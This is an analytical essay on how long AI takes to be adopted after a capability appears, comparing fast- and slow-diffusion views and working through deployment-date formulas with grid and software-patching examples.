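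In July the White House (2026) said Gold Eagle had already begun receiving and prioritising vulnerabilities. As of late November, the government does not appear to have published how many it had received, how many had patches or how long the repairs took. Moussouris had urged it to record a baseline at the start, because without one nobody could tell whether the programme had helped.

Gold Eagle's legal basis is also temporary. A 2015 law protects companies from some liability when they share information about cyber threats, and a White House official told The Record that Gold Eagle would be "fundamentally challenged" without that law. Congress has extended the law only until 11 December 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. The House of Representatives has passed a defence bill that would extend it through 2035, but by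 early November the Senate had not begun to debate its own version.

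## Whether AI will repeat the earlier lags

Some companies were using Claude Mythos Preview within weeks of its launch, yet seven months later most of the flaws Anthropic had reported still had no known patch. People who expect AI to spread quickly and people who expect it to take decades can both cite this record as evidence. They disagree about whether slow steps such as patching will stay slow as AI improves.

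Some of the wider dispute arises because forecasters are dating different events. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, separates when a capability first exists, when it is deployed in widely used products, and when it starts to have measurable effects on society. A computer scientist who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. Language models drafted most of the review and researchers checked it, so it is more useful as a guide to the arguments than as independent evidence.

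The review also reports a 69-year gap between two forecasts that a forecaster could easily mistake for an estimate of the adoption lag. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers' median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, while their median date for the full automation of labour was 2116. Sarma and colleagues say in their summary that the later date also requires economic deployment, but elsewhere they present the gap as an effect of how the survey worded its questions.

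### Why AI may take decades to spread

The best-known case for slow diffusion is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet. They expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades.

The essay separates invention (new AI methods, such as large language models) and innovation (products that use those methods) from diffusion. Its companion newsletter, renamed *AI as Normal Technology* after the essay, further divides diffusion into the time people need to learn a product and the changes that organisations and laws may need. The table adds an example from Narayanan's slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*.

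| Stage | Example | What slows it |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Researchers crowding around popular ideas |
| Products | AI code editor | Unreliable results, costly errors, knowledge that nobody has written down |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Learning the tool and changing habits |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Reorganising firms, changing laws, getting many parties to agree |

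Faster progress in methods does not remove the limits further down the table, so only evidence about products and their use can test Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction. They therefore told readers not to treat the disappointing launch of GPT-5 in 2025 as support for their view, or a future breakthrough as evidence against it.

Their main evidence from high-stakes work is a list of about 50 cases where predictive models were used to make decisions about individuals, for example by predicting whether a defendant will reoffend or a child is at risk of maltreatment. Most used regression, a decades-old statistical technique, with a few hand-picked variables. More complex machine learning was rare, and they found no use of transformers, the design behind today's language models.

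They attribute this lag largely to safety, because complex models are harder to test under all the conditions in which they will be used. Their example is a tool from Epic, which supplies hospital record systems. The tool predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and seemed highly accurate in internal tests. In hospitals it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. It had been trained partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. This made it seem accurate on past records, but a doctor who has prescribed antibiotics usually suspects an infection already.

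Neither example is clear evidence of a lag. An agency may keep an old regression because a newer model predicts people's behaviour hardly any better, in which case the agency is not lagging. Concern about safety did not stop hospitals from adopting Epic's tool, which was a bad one, though its failure is a good reason to test such tools more carefully.

Self-driving cars are a better example of a delay caused by safety. Developers had to improve their software, try it in slightly more realistic conditions, collect data and repeat, and safety limited how much they could expand each round. This process took more than two decades, whereas AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in hours by playing against itself.

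*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's reply to the essay, points out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months. It concludes that the long delay reflects how inefficiently current AI learns from data, which could improve.

More efficient learning would shorten the time a system needs to become good, but not the time needed to show that it is safe. A standard rule of statistics gives a rough idea of how long that takes. To be 95 per cent confident that the chance of a failure on any one day is below p, an operator needs about

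3 / p

days without a failure, if the days are independent. For a limit of one failure in 1,000 days, that means 3,000 days, or about eight years at one site. A hundred similar sites could collect the same number of days in a month, so sharing results would save a lot of time. However, Narayanan and Kapoor note that organisations are often reluctant to share sensitive data, and for a power grid a month of tests in May would include no winter peak.

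### Adopters who don't wait for permission

The AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and improves very fast. Its main objection to Narayanan and Kapoor is that they studied the most cautious adopters, when the most aggressive ones will determine how fast AI spreads. A doctor needs only a phone to check a treatment plan with ChatGPT, whereas a hospital that wanted a sepsis tool had to hold meetings, pay for an expensive contract, hire specialists to connect the software and train its doctors.

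The group cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19 to 79 per cent in a year. Both figures measure how many professionals used AI, not how much they used it.

A doctor's use of a chatbot does not give the hospital a system that monitors every patient overnight. Some institutions have begun formal adoption. The US Department of Veterans Affairs listed 166 uses of AI in health and medical services in 2025, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). But across the federal government, nearly 60 per cent of listed uses with a known status were still pilots or not yet deployed.

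Likewise, an engineer in a control room can ask a chatbot about an unfamiliar alarm without anyone's approval, but needs approval to connect the chatbot to the controllers. The AI Futures Project accepts that industrial uses face more barriers, especially if they require robots or rebuilt factories, but expects AI to help overcome those barriers.

Its argument also depends less on adoption by ordinary firms than on adoption by AI companies, the military, and politicians and their staff. It notes that the US Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies in 2025, a step that *AI 2027* had placed in late 2026. In cyber security, though, attackers are among the most aggressive adopters, while much of the damage depends on how quickly the slower defenders install patches.

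### Whether AI can speed up its own adoption

Advocates of fast diffusion rely most on an argument about AI systems that do not exist yet. As Sarma and colleagues summarise it, a sufficiently capable AI could learn how an organisation works and solve the problems that prevent its own deployment. It might clean up old records, write the software that connects it to existing systems, and retrain the staff. It would thereby supply much of the complementary investment that factory owners took decades to make. Competition between companies and between countries would push the remaining sceptics to adopt AI sooner.

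Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many of the obstacles lie outside the AI system, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. An AI model could draft a utility's application to its regulator in minutes, but the regulator would still have to hear from customers and decide.

Software development is the best test so far, because programmers have adopted AI quickly and face few regulations. *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2026) cites research on 100,000 developers who use GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. AI agents increased lines of code eightfold but releases by only 30 per cent. The paper attributes the difference to the three parts of the work, which are deciding what to build, building it, and delivering a tested product for which someone is accountable. AI has greatly shortened the second part and left the other two largely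 unchanged.

A short calculation, which is not in their essay, shows how far this evidence goes. If writing code takes up a share e of the time needed for a release, then making it instantaneous could raise the number of releases by at most

1 / (1 − e) − 1

Studies from before AI agents put e, the share of developers' time spent coding, between 9 and 61 per cent, so the maximum gain in output is between 10 and 156 per cent. An increase of 30 per cent could mean that coding had taken 23 per cent of developers' time and AI had eliminated all of it, or that coding had taken much more time and AI had eliminated only part of it. The figures support the claim that deciding and delivering limit output, but not the further claim that faster coding would now make little difference.

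Other evidence also suggests that AI creates work for people. In a study of developers who volunteered to have their coding sessions logged, the developers kept only 44 per cent of the code that agents produced in their saved changes. Code written with little human supervision introduced vulnerabilities at nine times the rate of code written by people alone. These volunteers may not be typical, but if the pattern held elsewhere, overloaded maintainers would have more flaws to repair.

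Developers can misjudge how much AI tools help them. Sarma and colleagues cite a randomised trial by the research organisation METR in which experienced open-source developers took 19 per cent longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20 per cent faster. The trial used tools from early 2025, so the slowdown may no longer apply, but the developers' misjudgement is still a reason to time the work instead of asking people how much time they saved.

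AI companies have also hired people to help with adoption. OpenAI engineers work with the tractor maker John Deere, and directly with farmers, on products such as personalised advice about pesticides. At least in 2025, then, a leading developer was not relying on its models alone for integration.

### Different speeds in different sectors

The two camps disagree more about AI in general than about particular sectors. Narayanan and Kapoor call adoption in software engineering exceptionally rapid, and the AI Futures Project expects more obstacles in industry. The International AI Safety Report 2026 similarly contrasts coding tools with health care, where it cites three to five further years. It also reports that experts disagree.

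Some critics of the essay accept much of what it predicts about diffusion. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, says that Narayanan and Kapoor might be completely right on that point. It objects that slow adoption reflects on the institutions and not on the technology, which could still change human life more than electricity did. That may be true, but anyone forecasting when a grid operator will use AI has to forecast what the institution will do as well.

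The same author argues that the personal computer is the wrong comparison for AI, because search engines, social media and smartphones spread within years. Those are good comparisons for a chatbot, but not for AI that needs a regulator's approval or a safety test.

Narayanan and Kapoor warn against looking for a middle position between their view and *AI 2027*. They argue that the two rest on different accounts of how technology affects society, so a mixture may be inconsistent. The warning makes sense on whether very advanced AI could remove every obstacle, but a forecaster can still expect fast adoption in one sector and slow adoption in another, just as 4G and solar power had very different lags. Sarma and colleagues likewise treat it as coherent to expect capable AI soon and economic change much later.

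One forecaster's record supports keeping the dates of technical feasibility and deployment separate. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, published an essay predicting what 2026 would look like. Narayanan and Kapoor call his technical predictions "eerily accurate" but say he mostly got the direction of social effects wrong, which he conceded.

### Late adoption followed by haste

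*The AI Adoption Gap* (Vaintrob, 2025) describes a scenario in which the US government falls behind for years, then rushes to deploy AI when a crisis or a new political priority forces it to act.

Vaintrob gives several reasons for the slow start. Federal agencies struggle to hire technical staff, buy software through complicated procurement rules and run outdated computer systems. Employees who try something new take a risk and gain little if it works. Meanwhile, companies that adopt early gain profits and experience that help them adopt the next system.

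A constant delay can also matter more as AI improves. Suppose a measure of AI capability doubles every year and an agency always runs two years behind. The agency will always have a quarter of the best available capability, but the absolute gap will double every year. That growing gap may be tolerable for an office that processes pension claims, but not for an agency that defends networks against attackers who use the latest models.

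In a crisis, agencies would have less time to test systems, secure them or develop their own. The AI would be more powerful by then, and Vaintrob expects fewer suppliers, so the government would have less bargaining power. Vaintrob therefore recommends steady adoption now, with teams of outside experts ready to help in an emergency.

But latecomers can sometimes copy what others have learned, as they did with factory electrification and perhaps with the Year 2000 repair. Copying only works if the borrowed system suits its new setting, and Epic's sepsis tool shows that good results in a developer's own tests do not guarantee a good fit elsewhere.

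Brookings' figures fit part of Vaintrob's account. Federal agencies listed more than 3,600 uses of AI in 2025, up from 710 in 2023, and the number of agencies that reported any rose from 21 to 41. Clearer reporting rules explain some of the increase, and agencies counted inconsistently, with some listing ordinary statistical programming languages. The agencies' inventories leave out the Defense Department, which Vaintrob says has 70 to 90 per cent of federal AI contracts. They also have no matching figures for companies, so they cannot show whether the gap with the private sector has grown.

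Many of the obstacles Vaintrob identified remain. The government advertised only 160 full-time jobs that explicitly required AI expertise between the start of 2025 and April 2026, when Brookings published its study. Budget planning begins 18 months before the financial year, and approval for some surveys of users can take six to nine months. Brookings notes that a pilot may be obsolete before an agency can expand it.

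Agencies also show signs of haste. They must report testing, monitoring and other safeguards for "high-impact" uses, in which AI output is the principal basis for a decision. Brookings found that some of this information was missing for more than 85 per cent of the high-impact uses already deployed. Agencies may have done the tests without reporting them, but the finding suggests that safeguards can lag behind deployment even without a crisis.

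### Evidence that could settle the disagreement

Researchers can already partly measure whether AI can supply its own complementary investments. They could follow a series of similar projects, such as connecting AI forecasting systems to utilities' data, and record how many hours of skilled work each one took, including work by the supplier's engineers. If the hours fell sharply with each new generation of AI and the systems still passed the same tests, the case for fast diffusion would be much stronger. If the models improved but the hours barely changed, Narayanan and Kapoor would be right about that kind of work. In software, it would be a similar sign of fast diffusion if the number of releases grew almost as quickly as the amount of code.

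Sarma and colleagues doubt that such evidence can show whether AI will repeat the earlier lags, because far more capable systems might overcome obstacles that today's systems cannot. Current data cannot rule that out, but they give no basis for estimating how many years such systems would cut from the lag.

A second disagreement concerns whether safety rules will survive competition. Narayanan and Kapoor think that liability law and industry regulation already slow high-stakes uses, and that societies can choose to strengthen them. They call their view "as much a prescription as a prediction", so the forecast could fail just because governments did not follow the advice. Their example of successful regulation is the limits on automated trading, which were introduced only after the technology had spread and the Flash Crash of 2010 had occurred.

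The AI Futures Project cites Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, which called itself "MechaHitler" after an update in 2025. The company took it offline briefly, then restored it, and millions of people kept using it. A social network's response is a poor guide to how a power company would respond, so a serious AI failure in a regulated industry would be more informative. If operators withdrew the system until it passed new tests, even while competitors kept using AI, that would show that the rules still constrained them, whereas restoring it within days with few changes would show that competitive pressure was stronger than the rules.

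Such failures may be rare, so researchers also need to know how often staff let AI make high-stakes decisions without proper supervision. Narayanan and Kapoor call the lack of data on this one of the most critical gaps. The federal inventories are a partial substitute. If the share of high-impact uses with complete safety information rose as the number of uses grew, that would suggest the rules were catching up with adoption.

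It remains unclear whether past lags came from the technology or from the adopters, though in factory electrification they came from both. AI makes the two causes easier to separate because a supplier can offer the same product to many organisations on the same day. Researchers could compare hospitals or utilities that have access to the same system but differ in ownership, regulation or budget.

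If better models bring slow organisations up to the level of fast ones, the technology probably caused much of the delay. If the same organisations stay behind through several generations of AI, the cause more likely lies with them or their regulators. Such a delay could still end quickly, as it did when China's national registry began publishing records to protect the country's internet routes.

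## How to turn a capability date into a deployment date

The simplest way to forecast when a sector will have an AI capability in use is to take the year when AI first reaches it and add a typical delay:

deployment date = capability date + adoption lag

This rule goes wrong if the lag starts from a different event, if organisations can do some of the work before the capability exists, or if either number is uncertain. The formulas and examples below are new, not published estimates, and their inputs are invented unless they come from a cited source or a case discussed earlier.

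### Matching the clocks

Most historical lags are measured from invention, when the technology was still too poor for most users. A demanding capability threshold may be reached decades later. A forecast that starts at that later date and adds a lag measured from invention counts the years of development twice.

Electrification shows how large the error can be. Suppose the threshold is electricity cheap enough for large factories to give up steam, which arrived in about 1914–17. Electric motors took 47 years from the first sale of power in 1882 to supply nearly 80 per cent of factory drive. Adding 47 years to 1914–17 gives 1961–64, but motors reached that share in 1929. The forecast is 32 to 35 years late because the lag already included the years from 1882 to the threshold. The correction is

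remaining lag = lag from invention − years from invention to the capability date

For electricity this leaves 12 to 15 years, which is right because the calculation uses electricity's own history. An AI forecaster must borrow a lag from another technology, which may have matured faster or more slowly, so it is safer to use a past lag that starts at a similar threshold.

The opposite mistake is to add a lag measured from a late stage of development to the date of an earlier stage. The two-year lag for 4G started at commercial launch, so adding it to the date of a laboratory demonstration leaves out the time needed to develop a product. The contrast between medical AI and coding tools in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), also uses different starting points. Medical AI often needs three to five extra years after it matches human accuracy in research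 settings, while coding assistants took one to four years after release to come into wide use. Comparing these lags therefore does not show how much more cautious hospitals are than software companies.

The capability date also depends on the required reliability. In 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, AI systems could complete software tasks that take people 2.5 hours about half the time, but reached 80 per cent success only on tasks of 20 to 30 minutes. These task lengths had been doubling about every seven months. At that rate, requiring 80 per cent success instead of 50 delays the capability date for a given task by 16 to 20 months. If task lengths doubled every four months, the delay would be 9 to 12 months. Even 80 per cent is probably too low for unsupervised professional work. A forecaster has to add the extra months to the lag only when starting from the 50 per cent date, because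 a date based on a stricter threshold already includes them.

### Work that can start early

Suppose a utility needs P years to get approvals, clean up its data and build interfaces, and then I years to install an AI system and train its staff. If it starts preparing in year S and AI reaches the threshold in year C, then

deployment date = the later of C and (S + P), plus I

If C is 2028, P is six years and I is two years, a utility that starts in 2026 is ready in 2032 and has the system in use in 2034. A utility that waits until 2028 to start has it in use in 2036. The lag from the capability date is six years for the first utility and eight for the second, although both buy the same technology.

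For the utility that started preparing in 2026, AI could reach the threshold as late as 2032 without delaying deployment. Better AI in 2027 would not bring deployment forward unless it also shortened the preparation.

Some preparation has to wait. A regulator can approve sensors and data links that would be useful anyway, but nobody can test an AI system that does not exist. If Q years of the work can start early and T years of testing require the actual system, the formula becomes

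deployment date = the later of C and (S + Q), plus T + I

If the six years are split into four of early work and two of testing, the utility that starts in 2026 still finishes in 2034, but one that started in 2022 would finish in 2032, not in 2030 as the first formula implies. A utility cannot finish before C + T + I, however early it begins.

Tewari lists what a firm needs to be ready, including usable data, integration skills, a way to evaluate results and competent users, and notes that a firm cannot acquire these by waiting for a better model. A pilot helps only if what the firm learns from it applies to the full system.

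Costa cites older research suggesting that a weaker technology in a prepared organisation can outperform a better one in an unprepared organisation. It also finds that most failures happen after the decision to adopt, while the organisation is putting the technology to work. Failures add to I when the organisation tries again. If a third of attempts fail and each attempt takes two years, installation takes three years on average.

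Early preparation may be wasted, because the capability may come late or never. Sarma and colleagues say governments face this dilemma and recommend that they start with investments that are worthwhile whenever advanced AI arrives. For a utility, cleaning up its equipment records would qualify, but building a custom interface for one supplier's unfinished product would not.

### Adding uncertain dates

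Forecasters often publish medians, the dates by which they think an event is as likely as not to have happened. Adding two medians does not usually give the median of the total.

Suppose AI will take an uncertain time to reach a threshold, and a company will then take an uncertain time to adopt it. Let both delays follow an exponential distribution with an average of 5 years, which means that the chance of finishing in the next month is always the same for anyone still waiting. The median of each delay is 5 × ln 2, or 3.5 years, because a few very long delays pull the average above the median. If the delays are independent, the chance that both have ended within t years is

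1 − (1 + t/5) × exp(−t/5)

The chance that both stages are finished reaches one half at 8.4 years. Adding the two medians gives 6.9 years, when the chance is only 40 per cent. The sum is too early because a long delay in one stage can add many years to the total, while a short delay in the other can save only a few. The error grows with the number of stages. With five such stages, the medians add up to 17 years, but the true median is 23. Averages can be added, so the average total for two stages is 10 years.

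Estimating the later of two uncertain dates from their averages causes a similar error. If capability and readiness are each equally likely to arrive in 2028 or 2034, independently, the average date for each is 2031. But the later of the two is 2034 in three cases out of four, so its average is mid-2032.

The capability may also never arrive, or organisations may never adopt it. Bengio and colleagues reproduce four scenarios from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which range from AI that has largely stopped improving by 2030 to AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks. If there is a 20 per cent chance that one of the two stages never ends, the median in the two-stage example rises from 8.4 to 10.6 years, and the average becomes undefined.

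The two delays may also depend on each other. If better AI helps organisations adopt it, an early capability date goes with a short lag, which makes very early and very late deployment dates more likely. If fast progress instead gives firms a reason to postpone full deployment, as in Tewari's model, an early capability date goes with a longer lag, and deployment dates vary less. If each delay has a standard deviation of 3 years, the standard deviation of their total is 4.2 years when they are independent, 5.2 when their correlation is 0.5, and 3.0 when it is −0.5.

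Uncertainty about AI progress can lengthen the lag. In Tewari's model, if the possible outcomes for next year's AI are spread more widely around the same average, waiting and pilots become more valuable, while the value of deploying now doesn't change. In the earlier example, changing the two outcomes from 1.2 and 2.4 to 0.6 and 3.0 raises the value of a pilot from 0.30 to 0.64, while deploying now still loses 0.10.

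### One attacker and many defenders

A deployment date also depends on how many organisations have to adopt. If 100 organisations have independent, exponentially distributed lags, again with an average of 5 years, the first will adopt after an average of 5/100 of a year, or about 18 days. The expected share that will have adopted after t years is 1 − exp(−t/5).

| Level of use | Time after the capability date |
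|---|---|
| First of the 100 | 18 days |
| Half | 3.5 years |
| 90 per cent | 11.5 years |
| 99 per cent | 23 years |

In cyber security, an attack may need only one adopter, while a defence may have to cover nearly everyone. Even if attackers and defenders adopted new capabilities equally slowly on average, attacks could begin within weeks while broad protection took more than a decade.

The 18-day figure is based on the assumption that an organisation might adopt on the first day. Attackers also need access to a suitable model, working tools and a target worth the effort. If this takes each of them at least six months, the first attack comes after six months and 18 days, and even a thousand attackers could bring it forward by at most 18 days. If instead only 10 of the 100 have the necessary skills, the average wait for the first attack is six months. Sarma and colleagues note that a new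 capability shifts the balance between attackers and defenders only if real-world barriers do not prevent its use.

Defence may need far fewer than 100 decisions. Suppose all the organisations depend on one supplier, whose own lag has the same distribution. They then all receive protection on the same day, after a median of 3.5 years. But there is a 10 per cent chance that the supplier takes longer than 11.5 years and leaves them all exposed. Browser makers are much quicker than that, and one of their updates can protect millions of people.

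Finding flaws also takes only one capable defender. When Mozilla used Claude to search Firefox for flaws, Firefox users could benefit without having an AI system of their own. Wide adoption matters mainly at the last step, when people install the fix.

### A grid example

One example is an AI system that recommends switching actions to a utility's control room staff, who approve each one. The system is in working use when operators rely on it in every shift. The ranges for approvals and testing are loosely based on experience with smart meters and grid sensors, and on the need to observe winter peaks.

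| Input | Range |
|---|---|
| Capability date (C) | 2027–2031 |
| Start of preparation (S) | 2026–2028 |
| Approvals, sensors and data links (Q) | 3–6 years |
| Testing the actual system (T) | 1–3 years |
| Installation and training (I) | 1–2 years |

The utility is ready in 2029 and finishes in 2031 if everything goes as fast as possible, but finishes in 2039 if everything goes as slowly as possible. Both extremes are unlikely because every input would have to be at the same end of its range. If the inputs are independent and all values within each range are equally likely, the central date is about 2035, and nine out of ten outcomes fall roughly between 2033 and 2037. The realistic range is wider because one federal rule or serious accident could slow several steps at once.

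The utility can begin its eight years of work in about 2027 and finish in about 2035. The simple rule would add those eight years to the middle capability date, 2029, and arrive at 2037, which is two years too late.

In this example, AI reaches the threshold after the utility is ready in only about 6 per cent of cases, so a more accurate capability forecast would hardly improve the deployment forecast. Finding out when the utility will apply for approval and how long its regulator usually takes would be more useful.

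The date for the whole sector is later. If utilities start preparing at an even rate between 2026 and 2036, half will have started by 2031. If the work takes each utility eight years on average, half would have the system by about 2039 and nine-tenths by about 2043.

### A patching example

Most steps in patching must happen in order, because a software owner cannot write a patch before someone finds the flaw. The table counts days from when an AI system finds a flaw. The times for releasing and installing a patch come from the cases on patching, and the other times are invented.

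| Step | Fast, days | Slow, days |
|---|---|---|
| Check the flaw and report it | 3 | 30 |
| Write and release a patch | 14 | 90 |
| Package the patch for users' systems | 0 | 21 |
| Install it | 9 | 43 |
| Total | 26 | 184 |

These totals describe a fast case and a slow case, not medians. A flaw at the back of a volunteer's long queue could take much longer than 184 days.

Suppose attackers get an equally capable model four to seven months (about 120 to 210 days) after defenders. In the fast case, defenders can install a fix before attackers have the model if they find the flaw by day 94 with a four-month head start, or by day 184 with a seven-month one. In the slow case, four months is too short even for a flaw found on the first day, and seven months is enough only for flaws found by day 26. Early access therefore helps slow organisations much less, even if they receive the model on the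 same day as fast ones.

Even without such a model, attackers may need only 2 to 14 days after a patch is released to exploit the flaw it fixes, so an organisation that takes 9 to 43 days to install the patch could be exposed for up to 41 days. Preparing before the patch arrives, such as by turning on automatic updates or setting up a test system, would shorten this period, but writing the patch faster would not.

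### How published forecasts treat deployment

Most published AI forecasts give capability dates, and some count very early use as part of the capability. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) forecasts when an "Automated Coder" will arrive, which it defines as the point when a company developing human-level AI would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. This definition includes adoption by one of the world's most eager users, but not the lag before ordinary firms adopt the technology.

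In that update, made about three months after the previous forecast, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. If a grid tool depended on a similar level of AI, the change would not affect the deployment date at a utility that won't be ready until 2032. It could bring deployment forward by more than a year at a software company that can adopt a new model immediately.

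A later AI Futures Project update describes its forecasts as "conditional on going as fast as is technically feasible", so they leave out deliberate slowdowns, such as a safety pause or a legal limit on training. Anyone who wants an unconditional deployment date has to allow for these slowdowns before adding the time users need to adopt the technology.

Other forecasts already include the lag. Bengio and colleagues cite Forecasting Research Institute survey results in which AI experts expected cultural resistance, missing infrastructure and opposition from regulators to still be limiting the deployment of self-driving vehicles in 2030. In the median scenario, the experts also expected AI to use 7.4 per cent of American electricity by the end of that year. Adding an adoption lag to either forecast would count the delay twice.

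Sarma and colleagues find that few forecasting methods address deployment directly. They rate the reliability of forecasts of AI's economic impact as low, below that of trends in computing power or investment. They also say that no model linking AI capabilities to wider social change has validated parameters. They recommend models for individual sectors that include regulation, organisation and infrastructure.

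Forecasters have begun to score predictions about AI capabilities. Sarma and colleagues describe Jacob Steinhardt's 2021–23 exercise, in which both AI experts and skilled general forecasters underestimated progress on tests such as MATH, a set of mathematics problems. In February 2026, the AI Futures Project graded the 2025 predictions from its scenario *AI 2027*, and it later judged that events were moving at about 70 to 90 per cent of the predicted speed. At that speed, an event two years into the scenario would take 2.2 to 2.9 years. This correction applies to the scenario's overall pace and does not show how long a hospital or power company takes to adopt AI.

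Adoption forecasts seem to have no comparable record. American firms' plans for AI at the start of 2025 matched the share using it six months later, but that is one result over a short period. Oliner and Sichel's forecast for computers in 2003 was too low, though it concerned economic growth, not the number of users. Neither result shows how accurately anyone can predict the use of AI on the grid in 2035.

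Forecasters could build a track record fairly quickly by predicting smaller steps. Sarma and colleagues recommend tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months ahead, because past tournaments identified people and methods that did consistently better than others. New York's utilities now have to report their use of AI twice a year. If the state publishes enough detail, forecasters could predict how many utilities will list a particular use, such as AI advice in the control room, in the next report, and find out within months whether they were right.
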